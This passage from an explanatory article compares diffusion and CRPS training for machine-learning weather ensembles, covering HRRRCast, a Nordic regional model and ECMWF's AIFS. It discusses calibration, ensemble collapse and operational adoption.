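Carpenter and colleagues made the most direct comparison for a regional model. Alongside the diffusion version of HRRRCast, they used the CRPS to train a version without diffusion, with 32 random numbers and two members as in FGN, and compared ten-member ensembles from each. The diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow, while the CRPS-trained ensemble's spread-to-error ratio was closer to 1 for most variables and lead times. Both ensembles were too narrow for hourly rainfall and radar echoes, the fields that matter most in a storm forecast.

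They kept diffusion anyway, arguing that it preserves sharper and more coherent storms. They note that adding a CRPS term to the diffusion model would be difficult because its training works on single denoised states, not whole forecasts. Their published comparison measures only spread, so it doesn't show how much sharpness the CRPS version would lose. Some loss is plausible, though, because the CRPS-trained Nordic model of Larsson and colleagues is missing fine detail.

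Larsson and colleagues also found both methods under-dispersed in their 25-member ensembles, with diffusion worse, especially at longer lead times. Early in CRPS training, their network sometimes learned to ignore the noise and produce nearly identical members, as though it were minimising the absolute error of a point forecast. Other groups have seen the same collapse. One avoided it by starting with a large ensemble and the standard CRPS, then switching to a smaller ensemble and the fair version.

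The two methods performed more similarly at ECMWF. In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues trained a diffusion version and a CRPS version of the centre's machine-learning model on a grid of about 111 km. They describe both as well calibrated and report that they took similar amounts of computation to train. The diffusion version was much slower to run because it needs 20 denoising steps for every 12 hours of forecast, although a 15-day member took only about 2.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Both versions started from perturbed weather states, so the test doesn't show how well either would do with random noise alone.

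ECMWF first ran the diffusion version experimentally, with 51 members twice a day. It then adopted CRPS training for AIFS ENS, which became operational in July 2025. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, uses FGN. Diffusion is still used for regional forecasting. As of October 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was running HRRRCast every hour in near-real time, with 18 members made by diffusion.
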